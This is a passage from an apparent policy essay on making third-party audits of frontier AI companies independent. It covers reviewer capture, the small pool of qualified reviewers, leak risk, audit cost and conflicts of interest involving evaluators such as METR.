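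Embedding reviewers in a company may also weaken their independence by making them more deferential to it. Andersen's auditors worked inside Enron for years. Bank regulators also station examiners inside the largest American banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. One interviewee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," and Beim found a culture of deference to the banks.

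Examiners have public salaries and legal powers, so pay cannot explain a lack of independence among them. People who share an office with engineers every day come to like them and to see problems as the engineers do. Developers and evaluators could limit this effect by moving evaluators between companies and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their conclusions.

Amodei's outline does not appear to settle who would choose the embedded evaluators or pay them. thezvi similarly asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they are good enough. If the developer makes these choices, the law would give reviewers more access without making them independent. If a public body assigned evaluators from a licensed pool and paid them from a levy on developers, the plan would address most of the sources of dependence in the table. Developers could still redact reports, and someone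 other than the developer should decide disputes over redactions.

### Objections

There may be too few independent reviewers for strict independence rules. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies building them. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. Barring everyone who had worked for a developer in the past two years might leave almost nobody to conduct reviews.

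This is a good reason to keep the bans narrow. A former OpenAI engineer could audit Anthropic, or parts of OpenAI they never worked on, as long as they hold no shares and are not negotiating for a job. Much of the work also doesn't require an AI specialist. An ordinary auditor can check whether a monitor was switched on. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations without enough expertise subcontract or form consortia.

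Developers also worry that secrets will leak, particularly if they cannot choose their evaluators. The worry is reasonable for model weights, because a thief who copies them has the whole model. It is weaker for documents that many employees already see. Anthropic's policy lets at least 200 employees read its complete Risk Reports, so a few outsiders under strict confidentiality terms would add little risk. A developer could be allowed to object to a particular evaluator on security grounds, and the regulator would decide whether the objection is genuine.

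A yearly audit would be a small expense for the largest companies. If it cost $10 million, Anthropic would earn that in about 80 minutes, but a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold would pay 2 percent of its revenue, which is a serious burden. A common fund could solve this by charging each developer in proportion to its revenue.

TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the Illinois bill would have private actors make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The bias experiments support part of this complaint, because a reviewer's ties bias their judgement most when the question is ambiguous. But without an outside auditor, the developer's own staff make the same subjective judgements with stronger ties to the company, so precise criteria would help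 in either case.

The most political objection is that the industry will capture whoever supervises it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies the economist George Stigler's argument that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. An earlier idea was to model an AI regulator on the body that supervises American stockbrokers. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted long delays and "pure regulatory capture" (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)).

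The criticism that reviews cause delay is fair for tests that a model must pass before release, but it does not apply to a yearly audit like the one in Illinois.

Critics also point to personal ties. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. This is compatible with METR's statement that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The tie affects METR's independence in appearance, but it is not evidence that METR has softened a finding. The article also says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion, but according to Anthropic's announcement, each company expects to invest at least that much in building capacity over five years.

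These ties would matter even more when METR assesses OpenAI. An evaluator close to Anthropic could be too lenient with Anthropic or too harsh on its main rival, and a rule that covers only ties to the company under review would miss the second problem. A supervisor should therefore check evaluators' ties to every frontier developer, and should not borrow staff from any of them.
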